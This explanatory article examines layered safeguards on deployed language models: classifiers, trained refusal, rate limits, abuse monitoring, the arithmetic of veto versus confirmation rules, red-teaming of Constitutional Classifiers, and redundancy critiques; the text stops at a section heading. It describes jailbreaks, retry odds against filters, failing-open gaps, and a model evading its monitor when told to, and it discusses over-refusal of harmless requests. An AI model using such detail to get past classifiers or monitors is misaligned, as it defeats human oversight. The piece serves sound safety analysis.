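# Overlapping Safeguard Layers in Deployed AI Systems

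## What a safeguard stack contains and how its decisions combine

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain chemistry and plan experiments, and some of the people who ask for this help intend harm. The companies that run these models therefore use several safeguards at once. They train the model to decline certain requests, run separate filters on inputs and outputs, limit how much each customer can ask for, and review accounts' past activity for signs of misuse. Each of these is a *safeguard layer*, a mechanism that can refuse, block, reroute, slow or flag a request, an answer or an agent's action. A *safeguard stack* is all the layers that act on the same traffic.

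Providers use more than one layer because every layer misses some misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of the company's strongest Claude models, describes a set of mechanisms "each of which alone does not provide perfect defense" and calls the combination defense in depth, a term from security engineering. The same layers also check the traffic of people who mean no harm, and sometimes flag it by mistake. How often a stack makes either kind of error depends on the quality of its layers and on the rule that combines their decisions.

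### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a study app how a snake venom lowers blood pressure. The app's developer has no model of its own, so the app sends the question to a model provider through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Products vary in which checks they run and in what order, but the question will go through roughly the following sequence.

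The first checks establish whether the sender's account is in good standing, whether it has used up its rate limit (a cap on requests or text per unit of time), and whether it has permission to use the model. OpenAI grants this permission narrowly for its specialist security models. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, approval covers one person or service, in one project, for one model, and customers of GPT-6 Cyber must also register the network addresses they will call from. These checks can slow or refuse requests and suspend accounts, but because they don't examine the prompt, they can't distinguish a patient attacker who stays under the cap from any other customer.

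They may not even identify the person asking. The provider's customer is the app's developer, and the student is one of perhaps thousands of people using a single account. In its developer guide to safety checks, OpenAI therefore recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for the end user that contains no personal information. The code lets OpenAI block one person when the whole organisation might otherwise lose access over what that person did. OpenAI leaves it to the developer to stop a blocked person from opening a new account in the app.

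The next layer, an input *classifier*, is a separate, usually smaller model that judges whether the text of a prompt falls in a restricted category. The system described in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* grades each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-level severity scale, and customers can add detectors for jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to bypass its safeguards). If a prompt is above the threshold, the system returns an error instead of an answer. Google's service returns a reason code when it blocks a prompt, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, but one code means only that the reason is unspecified.

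When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the response names the policy area, such as cyber or biology. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a developer can have the same request retried on another Claude model. Users of Claude Fable 5 have encountered this kind of *fallback*, from a more capable model to a less capable one, when asking about biology. OpenAI can hold back a response while another automated check runs, then release or withhold it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of this check is not in itself a finding that they broke a rule.

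An input classifier runs before the model answers, so its decision can't take into account whether the answer would have been a textbook paragraph on blood pressure or a purification protocol. It also can't verify that a user who claims to be a student is one. Anthropic warns developers that harmless security and life-science work can trigger the corresponding categories.

If the prompt gets through, it reaches the main model, whose own safeguard is *trained refusal*, a learned tendency to decline. The model can use the whole conversation and has more options than a filter. It can answer the safe half of a question or ask what the answer is for. Its refusals are also the hardest for software to detect. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases. A classifier's intervention carries a machine-readable refusal marker, failed input validation returns an error code, and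 the model's own refusal comes back as ordinary text, so a developer who counts the markers will undercount refusals. Only a classifier's decline triggers Anthropic's automatic fallback to a second model, so a student whom the main model refuses doesn't get one. The main model also can't see the student's history from other days or any other account's history unless somebody puts it in the prompt, and it can't take action on the account.

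While the model writes, an output classifier reads what it has written. The answer is better evidence than the prompt, because how alarming a prompt looks doesn't reliably predict whether the answer will be dangerous. Timing is difficult because most chat products stream, displaying the answer piece by piece as the model generates it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon's cloud service. In the default, synchronous mode, the filter holds each chunk of text until the scan finishes, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, the service sends text immediately and scans it at the same time. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the warning in this kind of mode can arrive about 1,000 characters after the offending text, by which point the user may have read well over a hundred more words. Microsoft advises apps that choose this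 mode to be ready to redact text already on the screen.

When an output classifier fires, the answer stops. Anthropic tells developers to discard any text already received. Google's filter clears the response and passes nothing back to the model, so it isn't prompted to try a safer wording.

An output filter may also be off or unavailable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, Google leaves its configurable response filters off unless the developer turns them on, though Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also describes built-in protections that nobody can disable, which cover the gravest harms, including child exploitation and dangerous weapons. When Microsoft's filter goes down or times out, Microsoft lets the request complete unfiltered, which engineers call failing open, and records an error that the developer has to look for. For agents, programs in which a model takes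 actions through tools, OpenAI instead advises developers to review each proposed action before it runs and to refuse it if the reviewer is unavailable. The software company Red Hat counts such checks on tool use as a third place for guardrails, after input and output. This check would not apply to the student's question, which needs no tools.

The layers described so far each deal with a single exchange, but another layer looks for patterns across many exchanges after the answers have been sent. Microsoft's abuse monitoring uses the classifiers' results to find patterns of harmful content, then scores them by how often the content appears, how severe it is and how deliberate it seems. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. OpenAI sorts requests into risk thresholds, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high ones gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past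 a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

Pattern review can detect a slow campaign that no single request would reveal, provided the classifiers flagged at least some of it. However, it cannot undo answers already given, and it has less data to examine when a customer has arranged for the provider to keep none. Presumably for that reason, OpenAI runs extra checks on individual requests from such customers in its cybersecurity programme.

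Human review comes last, and most traffic never reaches it. At Microsoft, AI models review flagged samples first, and an employee steps in when the automated verdict is too uncertain or the automated system is unavailable. According to Microsoft's account of how it handles customer data, that employee can open only material that the monitoring system has already flagged or tied to a suspicious pattern, one request at a time and with a manager's approval. This restriction protects privacy but also means that human review can't catch a case that every automated layer missed. Some customers with confidential data get permission to opt out of human review, which Microsoft acknowledges may make detection less accurate. Human reviewers add judgement about context and the authority to overturn a classifier's decision. A confirmed finding can lead to suspension, though the customer usually gets a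 chance to explain first.

The layers also interfere with one another for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, Anthropic's system doesn't retry a refused request on the fallback model if that model has hit its own rate limit, so the original refusal stands.

### Miss rate, false-alarm rate, base rate and precision

A *miss* is harmful content that a layer or a stack lets through, and the miss rate is the share of harmful content that gets through in this way. A *false alarm* is a flag on harmless content, whatever the system then does with it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless content that draws a flag. Both rates describe the layer. What a flag is worth depends on the traffic as well, because it depends on the *base rate*, the share of traffic that is actually harmful. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. With *m* for the miss rate, *f* for the false-alarm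 rate and *b* for the base rate:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The top of the fraction is the harmful content that the layer flags. The bottom is everything it flags.

A layer that misses 10% of harmful requests and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones can still produce mostly false flags when harmful requests are rare. In an illustrative case where it checks a million requests and one in a thousand is harmful, it catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. If one request in ten were harmful, the same layer with the same settings would have a precision of 91%. A test on a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts is therefore a poor guide to the share of correct flags in the reviewers' queue.

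The definitions leave room for argument over what counts as harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope, which includes research with both beneficial and harmful uses. If a vaccine researcher's virology question triggers the classifier, the flag is correct under this definition, though it would be a false alarm if judged by actual harm. Anthropic also sets the classifier to block a *safety margin* of content that is probably harmless but close to harmful content. False alarms in the margin are a policy choice, so a better classifier would remove them only if the company also narrowed the margin.

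A false alarm is also different from a *false refusal*, which is a harmless request that gets no answer. If a classifier wrongly flags the student's question and the system reroutes it to a weaker model that answers it, the student still gets help, though perhaps of lower quality. The main model can also refuse a harmless question that no classifier flagged, and a count of flags would miss that false refusal.

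Some misses are similarly hard to classify. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of pattern-matching rules and several AI judges on proposed agent actions. Each could answer "review", which hands the case to a person. One judge answered "review" on 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Those answers count as catches only if a competent person is there to review the cases. Yang scored "review" answers both as catches and as misses, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions.

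### Any-layer veto and confirmation

Two layers can each flag a request or pass it, so a system needs a rule for when they differ. An *any-layer veto* blocks the request if either layer flags it, while confirmation blocks it only if a second layer also flags it.

The two rules move the errors in opposite directions. Under a veto, harmful content gets through only if every layer misses it, while a single mistaken layer is enough to stop harmless content, as Yang points out. Confirmation swaps these: one miss is enough to let harm through, and a false alarm needs two mistakes on the same request. If the layers err independently of each other, the arithmetic is short:

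- Veto: miss rate *m*₁*m*₂; false-alarm rate 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂).
- Confirmation: miss rate 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂); false-alarm rate *f*₁*f*₂.

Give both layers the figures used above, 10% missed and 1% falsely flagged. The veto misses 10% of 10%, which is 1%, and falsely flags 1.99%. Confirmation misses 19%, nearly twice as much as one layer alone, and falsely flags 0.01%. On the same million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the results are:

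| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Two layers, any-layer veto | 10 | about 19,880 | 5% |
| Two layers, confirmation | 190 | about 100 | 89% |

Most of the disagreement over stacking concerns the tradeoff in the second row. Adding a second layer with a veto stops 90 more harmful requests and flags about 9,890 more harmless ones, which is about 110 false alarms per additional catch. The first layer produced about 11 per catch. The second layer classifies as well as the first, but it has fewer harmful requests left to find in the same amount of harmless traffic. With five such layers, the veto would miss one harmful request in 100,000 and falsely flag 4.9% of harmless requests.

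Whether 110 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the catch prevents. They may be acceptable for stopping a recipe that could help somebody cause mass casualties, but almost certainly not for stopping insults.

The arithmetic also assumes that layers err independently, which real layers do not reliably do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same veto formulas and warns that layers built from one model family fail together, in which case the veto misses more than the product of the miss rates predicts. False alarms can also exceed the prediction. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a small open-weight model. Tests of the individual safeguards predicted that the stack would reject 60% of harmless prompts, but it rejected 83%. Both rates come from a laboratory set-up and would be too high for any product,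 but the gap between them is a reason to measure a stack as a whole.

Deployed systems use both rules, often on the same request. Where a provider has set its layers to block, the immediate decision is usually a veto: if the input classifier, the model or the output classifier blocks the request, the student gets no answer from that model. Account penalties tend to require confirmation. Microsoft puts a classifier's flag through a second automated review, and sometimes a human one, before it acts against a customer. OpenAI's delayed responses work similarly on a small scale, since suspicion triggers a second check, which decides the outcome. This pattern makes sense because wrongly blocking a question does less harm than wrongly closing an account. However, it assumes that one blocked question does little harm, and someone whose daily work is close to a restricted category faces blocks every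 day.

### Three views

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to build. Some think providers should add layers, because every layer misses some attacks and each new one gives an attacker another obstacle to beat. Anthropic's defense in depth is an example of this view. Others think providers should use fewer layers, because beyond a few good ones, each addition mostly catches what the others already catch while adding more false alarms. A third group thinks the arrangement of layers matters more than the number. They favor a *cascade*, in which a first check that uses little compute passes suspicious traffic to a more compute-intensive check that decides. They would also send flagged requests to a weaker model and open a separate route for professionals whose identity and purpose the provider has verified.

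The disagreement is largely about measurable facts. If two layers miss the same content, the second adds little protection, and the case for adding layers weakens. If a blocked user gets the same help from another model within minutes (*displacement*), even a correct block prevents less harm than the tables indicate. Human confirmation works only while reviewers read each alert carefully, so it could fail if many false or unimportant alerts reduce their attention (*alert fatigue*). A stack also needs a way to resolve conflicting decisions from two layers, and it's far from obvious that the most cautious decision should always apply.

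## The case for adding layers

Supporters of adding layers doubt that better engineering will produce a single layer that never fails. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it conceded that making any model fully robust against jailbreaks is probably impossible.

### Multiplying the misses

As the two-layer example showed, miss rates multiply when layers fail independently and any one of them can block. Three such layers that each miss 10% together miss 0.1%. To match that with one classifier, a company would have to cut the classifier's miss rate a hundredfold, which is probably much harder than building two more that each miss 10%.

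*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* complains that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". If layers fail independently, the value of a new layer can be calculated exactly, because it multiplies the remaining misses by its own miss rate. Even a poor layer that misses half of what it checks will halve the misuse that gets through, however good the other layers are.

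*CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for government chatbots, applies this argument to attacks that unfold over several messages. It starts with a single layer that such attacks beat more than 90% of the time, then multiplies estimated bypass rates for four layers to get a far lower figure. The estimates come from earlier literature, so the result is calculated rather than measured on a working system. *CivicShield* also warns that three of the four layers rely on the meaning of the text, so an attack that fools one of them may fool the others.

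Supporters can still defend adding layers if the layers turn out not to be independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer reduces successful attacks whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of harmful requests and the second catches only 30% of those misses, rather than the 90% that independence would have predicted. Together they still miss only 7% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the first layer alone.

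### Layers that look at different things

Supporters' second argument is that different layers check different material, with some checking the prompt, some the answer and some the account's history. The multiplication argument would apply even if every layer checked the same text.

Some misuse is visible to only one of these layers. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products to do something harmful. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time cannot detect this pattern, because each step is permissible on its own.

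Two layers that catch different kinds of misuse can together miss even less than the product of their miss rates. For example, half of all misuse might be obvious from the prompt and the other half only from the account's history, with one layer catching everything in each half. Each layer misses 50%, so the pair would miss 25% if their misses were independent. Instead, the pair misses nothing, because each layer catches everything the other misses. Real layers don't divide misuse nearly this cleanly, but the example shows why supporters of adding layers care so much about variety.

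The same reasoning applies to agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes safeguards at different stages as complements and says designers shouldn't trade one for another. If an attacker has corrupted the information an agent reads, a check on its final action can't fully undo the damage. An agent with clean information still needs limits on what it may do. On this view, designers should respond to a weakness in one safeguard by keeping it and adding protection at another stage.

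This argument also restricts what counts as another layer. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) borrows the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research, in which each defense is a slice with holes and harm occurs only when the holes line up. In the paper's analogy, a language model is a donut, a single slice with a large hole in the middle. Further safety training can shrink the hole, but the provider still has one layer, even if it trains the model to refuse in three different ways.

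The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, covers the widest range of layers, including measures well outside the AI system such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. It compares layering to the control of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together reduce infections substantially. It concludes that current techniques all have flaws and that layering them "can offer much stronger protection". It is more cautious about the evidence, since little is known about how well safeguards work across real uses. It also defines defense in depth as layers of *independent* safeguards, so its definition assumes independence, which is the hardest part of the argument.

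### Why the number of tries matters

After a refusal, an attacker can reword the request and try again. If each try succeeds with probability *q*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

A stack that stops 99% of attempts has a *q* of 1%. Someone with 100 tries will beat it 63% of the time, and someone with 10 tries about 10% of the time. When *q* and *k* are both small, the chance of success is close to *q* times *k*, so allowing a tenth as many tries lowers it about as much as cutting *q* to a tenth. A rate limit therefore belongs in the stack even though it doesn't inspect prompts. A limit of ten tries a day also spreads 100 attempts over ten days, and by then the account has a long record of refused requests for somebody to notice.

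An attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker can retry. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rate of sophisticated prompt injection attacks (inputs written to get around a model's safeguards) at about half within ten tries, based on developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If the tries were independent, each would succeed roughly 7% of the time, so a defense that stops 93% of single tries would still fail about half the time against an attacker who made ten.

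Newer models do much better. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But by the same formula, at least one of 100 tries against Astra would succeed about 19% of the time. These figures illustrate the effect of retries, not the value of a particular rate limit, because an attacker who plants instructions in web pages isn't the customer whose account is limited. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests score persistence directly, and a model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts.

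A harmful project that needs several answers is harder to complete than one that needs a single answer, though retries make each answer easier to get. Suppose a project needs five separate answers and each try at an answer has a 1% chance of success. With 100 tries per answer, the attacker completes the project about 10% of the time. With 10 tries per answer, the chance falls to about 8 in a million. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological and chemical weapons. It worries less about one response getting past one layer than about persistent probing, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting.

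This reasoning fails if the attacker finds a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that works on most forbidden questions in a field. The technique that gets the first answer then also gets the others, so the chances of success at the five steps can no longer be multiplied together. Much of the research on layered safeguards therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks.

### An early test: Constitutional Classifiers

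The best-known early experiment is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which put an input classifier and an output classifier around Claude models that already had refusal training. The researchers trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and restricted content. For example, the chemistry rules permitted explaining school-level material but restricted content about acquiring controlled chemicals. When a new danger appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new training data.

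The output classifier scores the answer after each token (a word or piece of a word) to estimate whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. The two classifiers also complement each other, because the input classifier can block prompts designed to get around the output classifier.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to draw detailed answers to ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Participants spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours and submitted 113 attacks, but none got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The test was demanding because participants knew how the system worked and received some feedback. But they could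 collect payment at half the detail, so they had little reason to push further.

The researchers then used a sample of the participants' prompts to compare different sets of layers:

| Layers in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusal | about 14% |
| Trained refusal and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusal, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

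This is good evidence for layering, since the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past every earlier safeguard. The sample may understate the contribution of trained refusal, which looks tiny. Success was low even without safeguards, probably because participants had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers were no longer very useful. The researchers also didn't report results for the output classifier alone, so the table can't show whether the two classifiers erred independently.

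The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Sharma and colleagues built a second version with smaller classifiers, more examples of permitted content and new thresholds, this time aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 sampled conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. A successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, has since rearranged the design, partly to reduce that overhead.

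Supporters saw the second version as the more important result. The prototype had shown that a stack could resist determined attackers, but it also refused nearly half of its users. The redesign suggested that most of those refusals were avoidable. However, the participants never attacked the second version, so the evidence of resistance to human attackers and the evidence of a low refusal rate come from different systems.

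### Small costs and a rare catastrophe

Even a well-designed layer will block some harmless requests. Supporters accept those errors because they consider blocking a harmless request far less serious than letting a harmful one through.

In the earlier example, a second layer with a veto produced about 110 false alarms for each additional catch. If each false alarm wastes ten minutes, each additional catch takes about 18 hours of people's time. Suppose that one in a million of these catches prevents an attack that would have killed a million people. Each catch then saves one life on average, which is well worth 18 hours. These numbers are invented, but supporters need only roughly similar ones, which are most plausible where the worst outcome is a pandemic or the failure of a power grid.

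*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants and other fields that use layered defenses. In these fields, failures tend to have severe consequences, systems tend to be complex and threats tend to be uncertain. The paper argues that the same is true of advanced AI.

Anthropic uses the cost argument to justify giving Fable 5's classifiers a much wider safety margin than at any earlier launch. The wider margin catches more borderline misuse and also acts as a buffer against jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one narrow behavior. If the classifiers block a wide band of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones, a minor jailbreak may unlock only requests in that band and give the attacker nothing of value.

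Anthropic says that harmless and harmful work in biology can look the same. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A malicious user can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research. For this reason, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

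Anthropic also defends the broad block by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. With the block in place, everyone got Fable 5 immediately except people with biology questions, who got a weaker model. This left almost nobody worse off than a delay would have. But that justifies the block only until a narrower one is ready, and Anthropic did loosen it in August. The argument also serves Anthropic's interest in releasing early.

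### The layers around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar choice for Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own risk rules. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wanted protection against both malicious users and Astra taking unauthorised harmful actions.

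The first layer against malicious users is trained refusal. In a test of the model alone, Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity requests that other AI models had written to jailbreak OpenAI's models, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An account layer can change how the model behaves. OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher risk, and the model then also declines most requests that could serve either attack or defense.

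A separate, fast classifier then checks the conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics and passes anything relevant to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block the response. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the answering model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer for another check. The remaining layers are OpenAI's action against suspicious accounts and its vetting of users for the most sensitive capabilities, both described earlier.

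A monitor serves as the layer aimed at Astra's own behavior, checking the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. OpenAI applies it to nearly all external use involving tools, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". The monitor runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to try. The company regards good training as the main protection and the monitor as a backup.

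For biology and chemistry, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". The company is trying to create the independence that the multiplication argument relies on, rather than taking it for granted.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, OpenAI told users to expect more friction than it ultimately intends. It warned that the checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

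In an outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Misses roughly halved, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. Supporters of layering are willing to make this kind of tradeoff when the danger is severe enough. The test can't show how much any one layer contributed, because both the model and its safeguards had changed.

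### What the case assumes

The case for adding layers depends on several assumptions:

- Layers mostly miss different things. Researchers including Yang have tried to measure how far this holds.
- Retries don't get much easier with practice. The formula treats each try as a fresh draw, but an attacker who learns from refusals will have a rising chance of success. Rate limits also assume that attackers can't simply open more accounts.
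- A false alarm costs little, and the false alarms don't fall so heavily on one group, such as biologists or security researchers, that many small costs add up to a large one.
- A correct flag leads to the right action in time. During Anthropic's red-teaming programme, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Where the flag goes to a person, that person must have time to examine it.
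- Attackers can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic believes this is true of Fable 5's most advanced biological abilities. It was not true of the security work in a jailbreak that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026: when Anthropic checked, several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

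## The case for fewer layers

Besides causing more false alarms, an extra safeguard can make a system more dangerous. This argument for fewer layers comes from the study of accidents in reactors, aircraft and spacecraft, and it is decades older than today's language models.

### Safety devices that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies make serious accidents unavoidable, because their parts interact in ways nobody planned and a failure spreads before anybody can stop it. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow thought that adding warnings and safeguards, the usual engineering response to danger, could backfire because each addition gives the system more parts that can interact. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Farnam Street's *An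 Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* describes another case at the Fermi reactor, where an emergency safety device broke off and blocked the coolant flow.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that backups also need managing. If an aircraft engine fails, something has to detect the failure, cut the fuel and adjust the rudder to compensate for the lost thrust. The device that does this can fail too. A second copy of it doesn't solve the problem, because something then has to choose which copy to follow. Perrow thought the Space Shuttle had so many backups that even its designers couldn't predict its behavior.

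In a safeguard stack, the equivalent device is the software that passes text between layers, collects their decisions and acts on them. It has failed in Anthropic's red-teaming programme, where an error let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it. Layers can also interfere with one another directly. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a safeguard that alters the prompt changes what later safeguards see, so tests of each one alone can't predict how the stack will perform. But neither case shows that an extra layer made a stack less safe. Even with the error, Anthropic's participants saw less text than they would have seen without an output classifier.

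*Beyond Normal Accidents*, a safety paper that draws mainly on aerospace accidents, calls Perrow's theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about whether people can deal with such systems. Perrow himself wrote that two aircraft engines are better than one and four better than two, though this isn't always true.

### One failure that disables the rest

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that more guards could mean less security and described three ways this might happen.

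The first is a *common-mode error*, a fault that makes every component fail. Sagan's example is the jet engine. A spare engine can keep a plane flying if the others stop, but it is also one more engine that could explode and destroy the aircraft. Downer gives some deliberately unrealistic figures that make the tradeoff easy to calculate. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane, and the plane can fly on any one engine. With *n* engines, the chance of disaster is:

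1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

With n engines, the chance of an explosion is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which rises with every engine, and the chance that all the engines stop without an explosion is 0.09ⁿ, which falls. The total chance of disaster is 10% with one engine, 2.8% with two, 3.0% with three and 3.9% with four. The second engine makes the plane much safer, but the third and fourth make it more dangerous. Using realistic figures, Boeing concluded that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with more.

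At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the exploding engine is a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and every new recruit could be one. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a bigger force can also cope better with a traitor. One traitor could decide a fight between five guards and three attackers, but probably not if there were 20 guards. A bigger force also has enough people to have two present for every critical task.

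A common-mode error is worse than a shared blind spot. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight in 1996 after its guidance computer and an identical backup shut down for the same reason, milliseconds apart. The backup failed to prevent the crash but did not cause it.

The closest evidence on AI safeguards concerns shared blind spots. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's laboratory tests, seven safeguards surrounding the same model tended to fail on the same harmful requests. The shared model might be the reason, since an input that pushes it away from its usual safe behavior might also mislead a filter that relies on its word probabilities or internal activity. But the researchers couldn't establish this, partly because some requests are easier than others to get past any safeguard.

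A new layer would be more like the exploding engine if its failure disabled the other layers. For example, an added classifier could overload a service that every filter depends on, and the filters could let traffic through whenever that service is down. Microsoft's filter does let requests through when it times out, but the rest of this scenario is only an analogy.

### Guards who rely on each other

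Sagan calls the second mechanism *social shirking*. Unlike mechanical parts, people know that they have backups, and they may make less effort if they expect a colleague to step in.

Sagan illustrated this with a model in which one guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried a milder assumption, that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. If an attack fails whenever at least one guard stops it, and the guards succeed or fail independently, the two assumptions give these results:

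| Guards | Attacks stopped, Sagan's assumption | Attacks stopped, Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the best force has two guards and a force of six is useless, while under Bunn's, six guards still do much better than one. Bunn considered his version more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, and the people who run those sites evidently don't think a handful of extra guards makes the whole force worthless. But he pointed out that there were no public data on how strong the effect is. He suggested measuring it in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged with weapons similar to those used in laser tag.

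The people who build and use classifiers can shirk in this sense, though the classifiers themselves can't, because they have no expectations about one another. An engineer might accept a higher miss rate in an input filter because an output filter will run later. An app developer might skip safety testing on the assumption that the model provider filters everything. That assumption would be wrong for Google's configurable response filters, which are off by default on recent models. Both examples are analogies, not documented cases of shirking.

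### Taking more risk because there is a backup

The third mechanism is *overcompensation*, in which people who feel protected take more risk. Sagan cites research on laws requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles. He says poisonings rose because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 may be a much more serious example. A critical joint in the booster rocket had two O-rings, and the second was supposed to seal the joint if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, NASA's contractor, worried that cold weather would affect the first ring. According to an account that Farnam Street quotes, four senior managers at the company supported a delay at first but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The launch went ahead, and the cold disabled both rings.

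If this account is right, the Challenger disaster combined a common-mode error with overcompensation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributes the launch to NASA procedures that had gradually made risky launches seem normal. According to the first account, faith in the backup explains why nobody pressed harder for a delay that night, and Vaughan's explanation does not.

An AI company would be overcompensating if it released a more dangerous model, or gave an agent more access, because its safeguards seemed strong, and the added danger outweighed the protection. Anthropic says it could release Fable 5 earlier because it blocked biology questions so broadly. That alone isn't evidence of a mistake, because one purpose of safeguards is to make releases possible. It also doesn't show whether the earlier release added more risk than the safeguards removed, so the parallel with Sagan's examples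 remains an analogy.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) tested all three mechanisms in a computer simulation. The simulated managers hired more guards whenever they thought security was too low. Security rose at first, but then fell as the force outgrew the managers' ability to supervise it and more infiltrators got in. Shirking alone didn't reduce security, though it meant the managers needed more guards. Overcompensation alone didn't make the policy backfire either, but it left less room for error if infiltrators got in. When the managers expanded supervision along with the number of guards, security reached its target.

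Ghaffarzadegan chose the model's numbers rather than measuring them, so the simulation can't show how common these problems are. He also notes that Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy. But the results suggest that common-mode errors deserve the most attention. If the comparison with guards holds, a company that adds layers also needs more people to test and maintain them.

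### Objections from people who use the models

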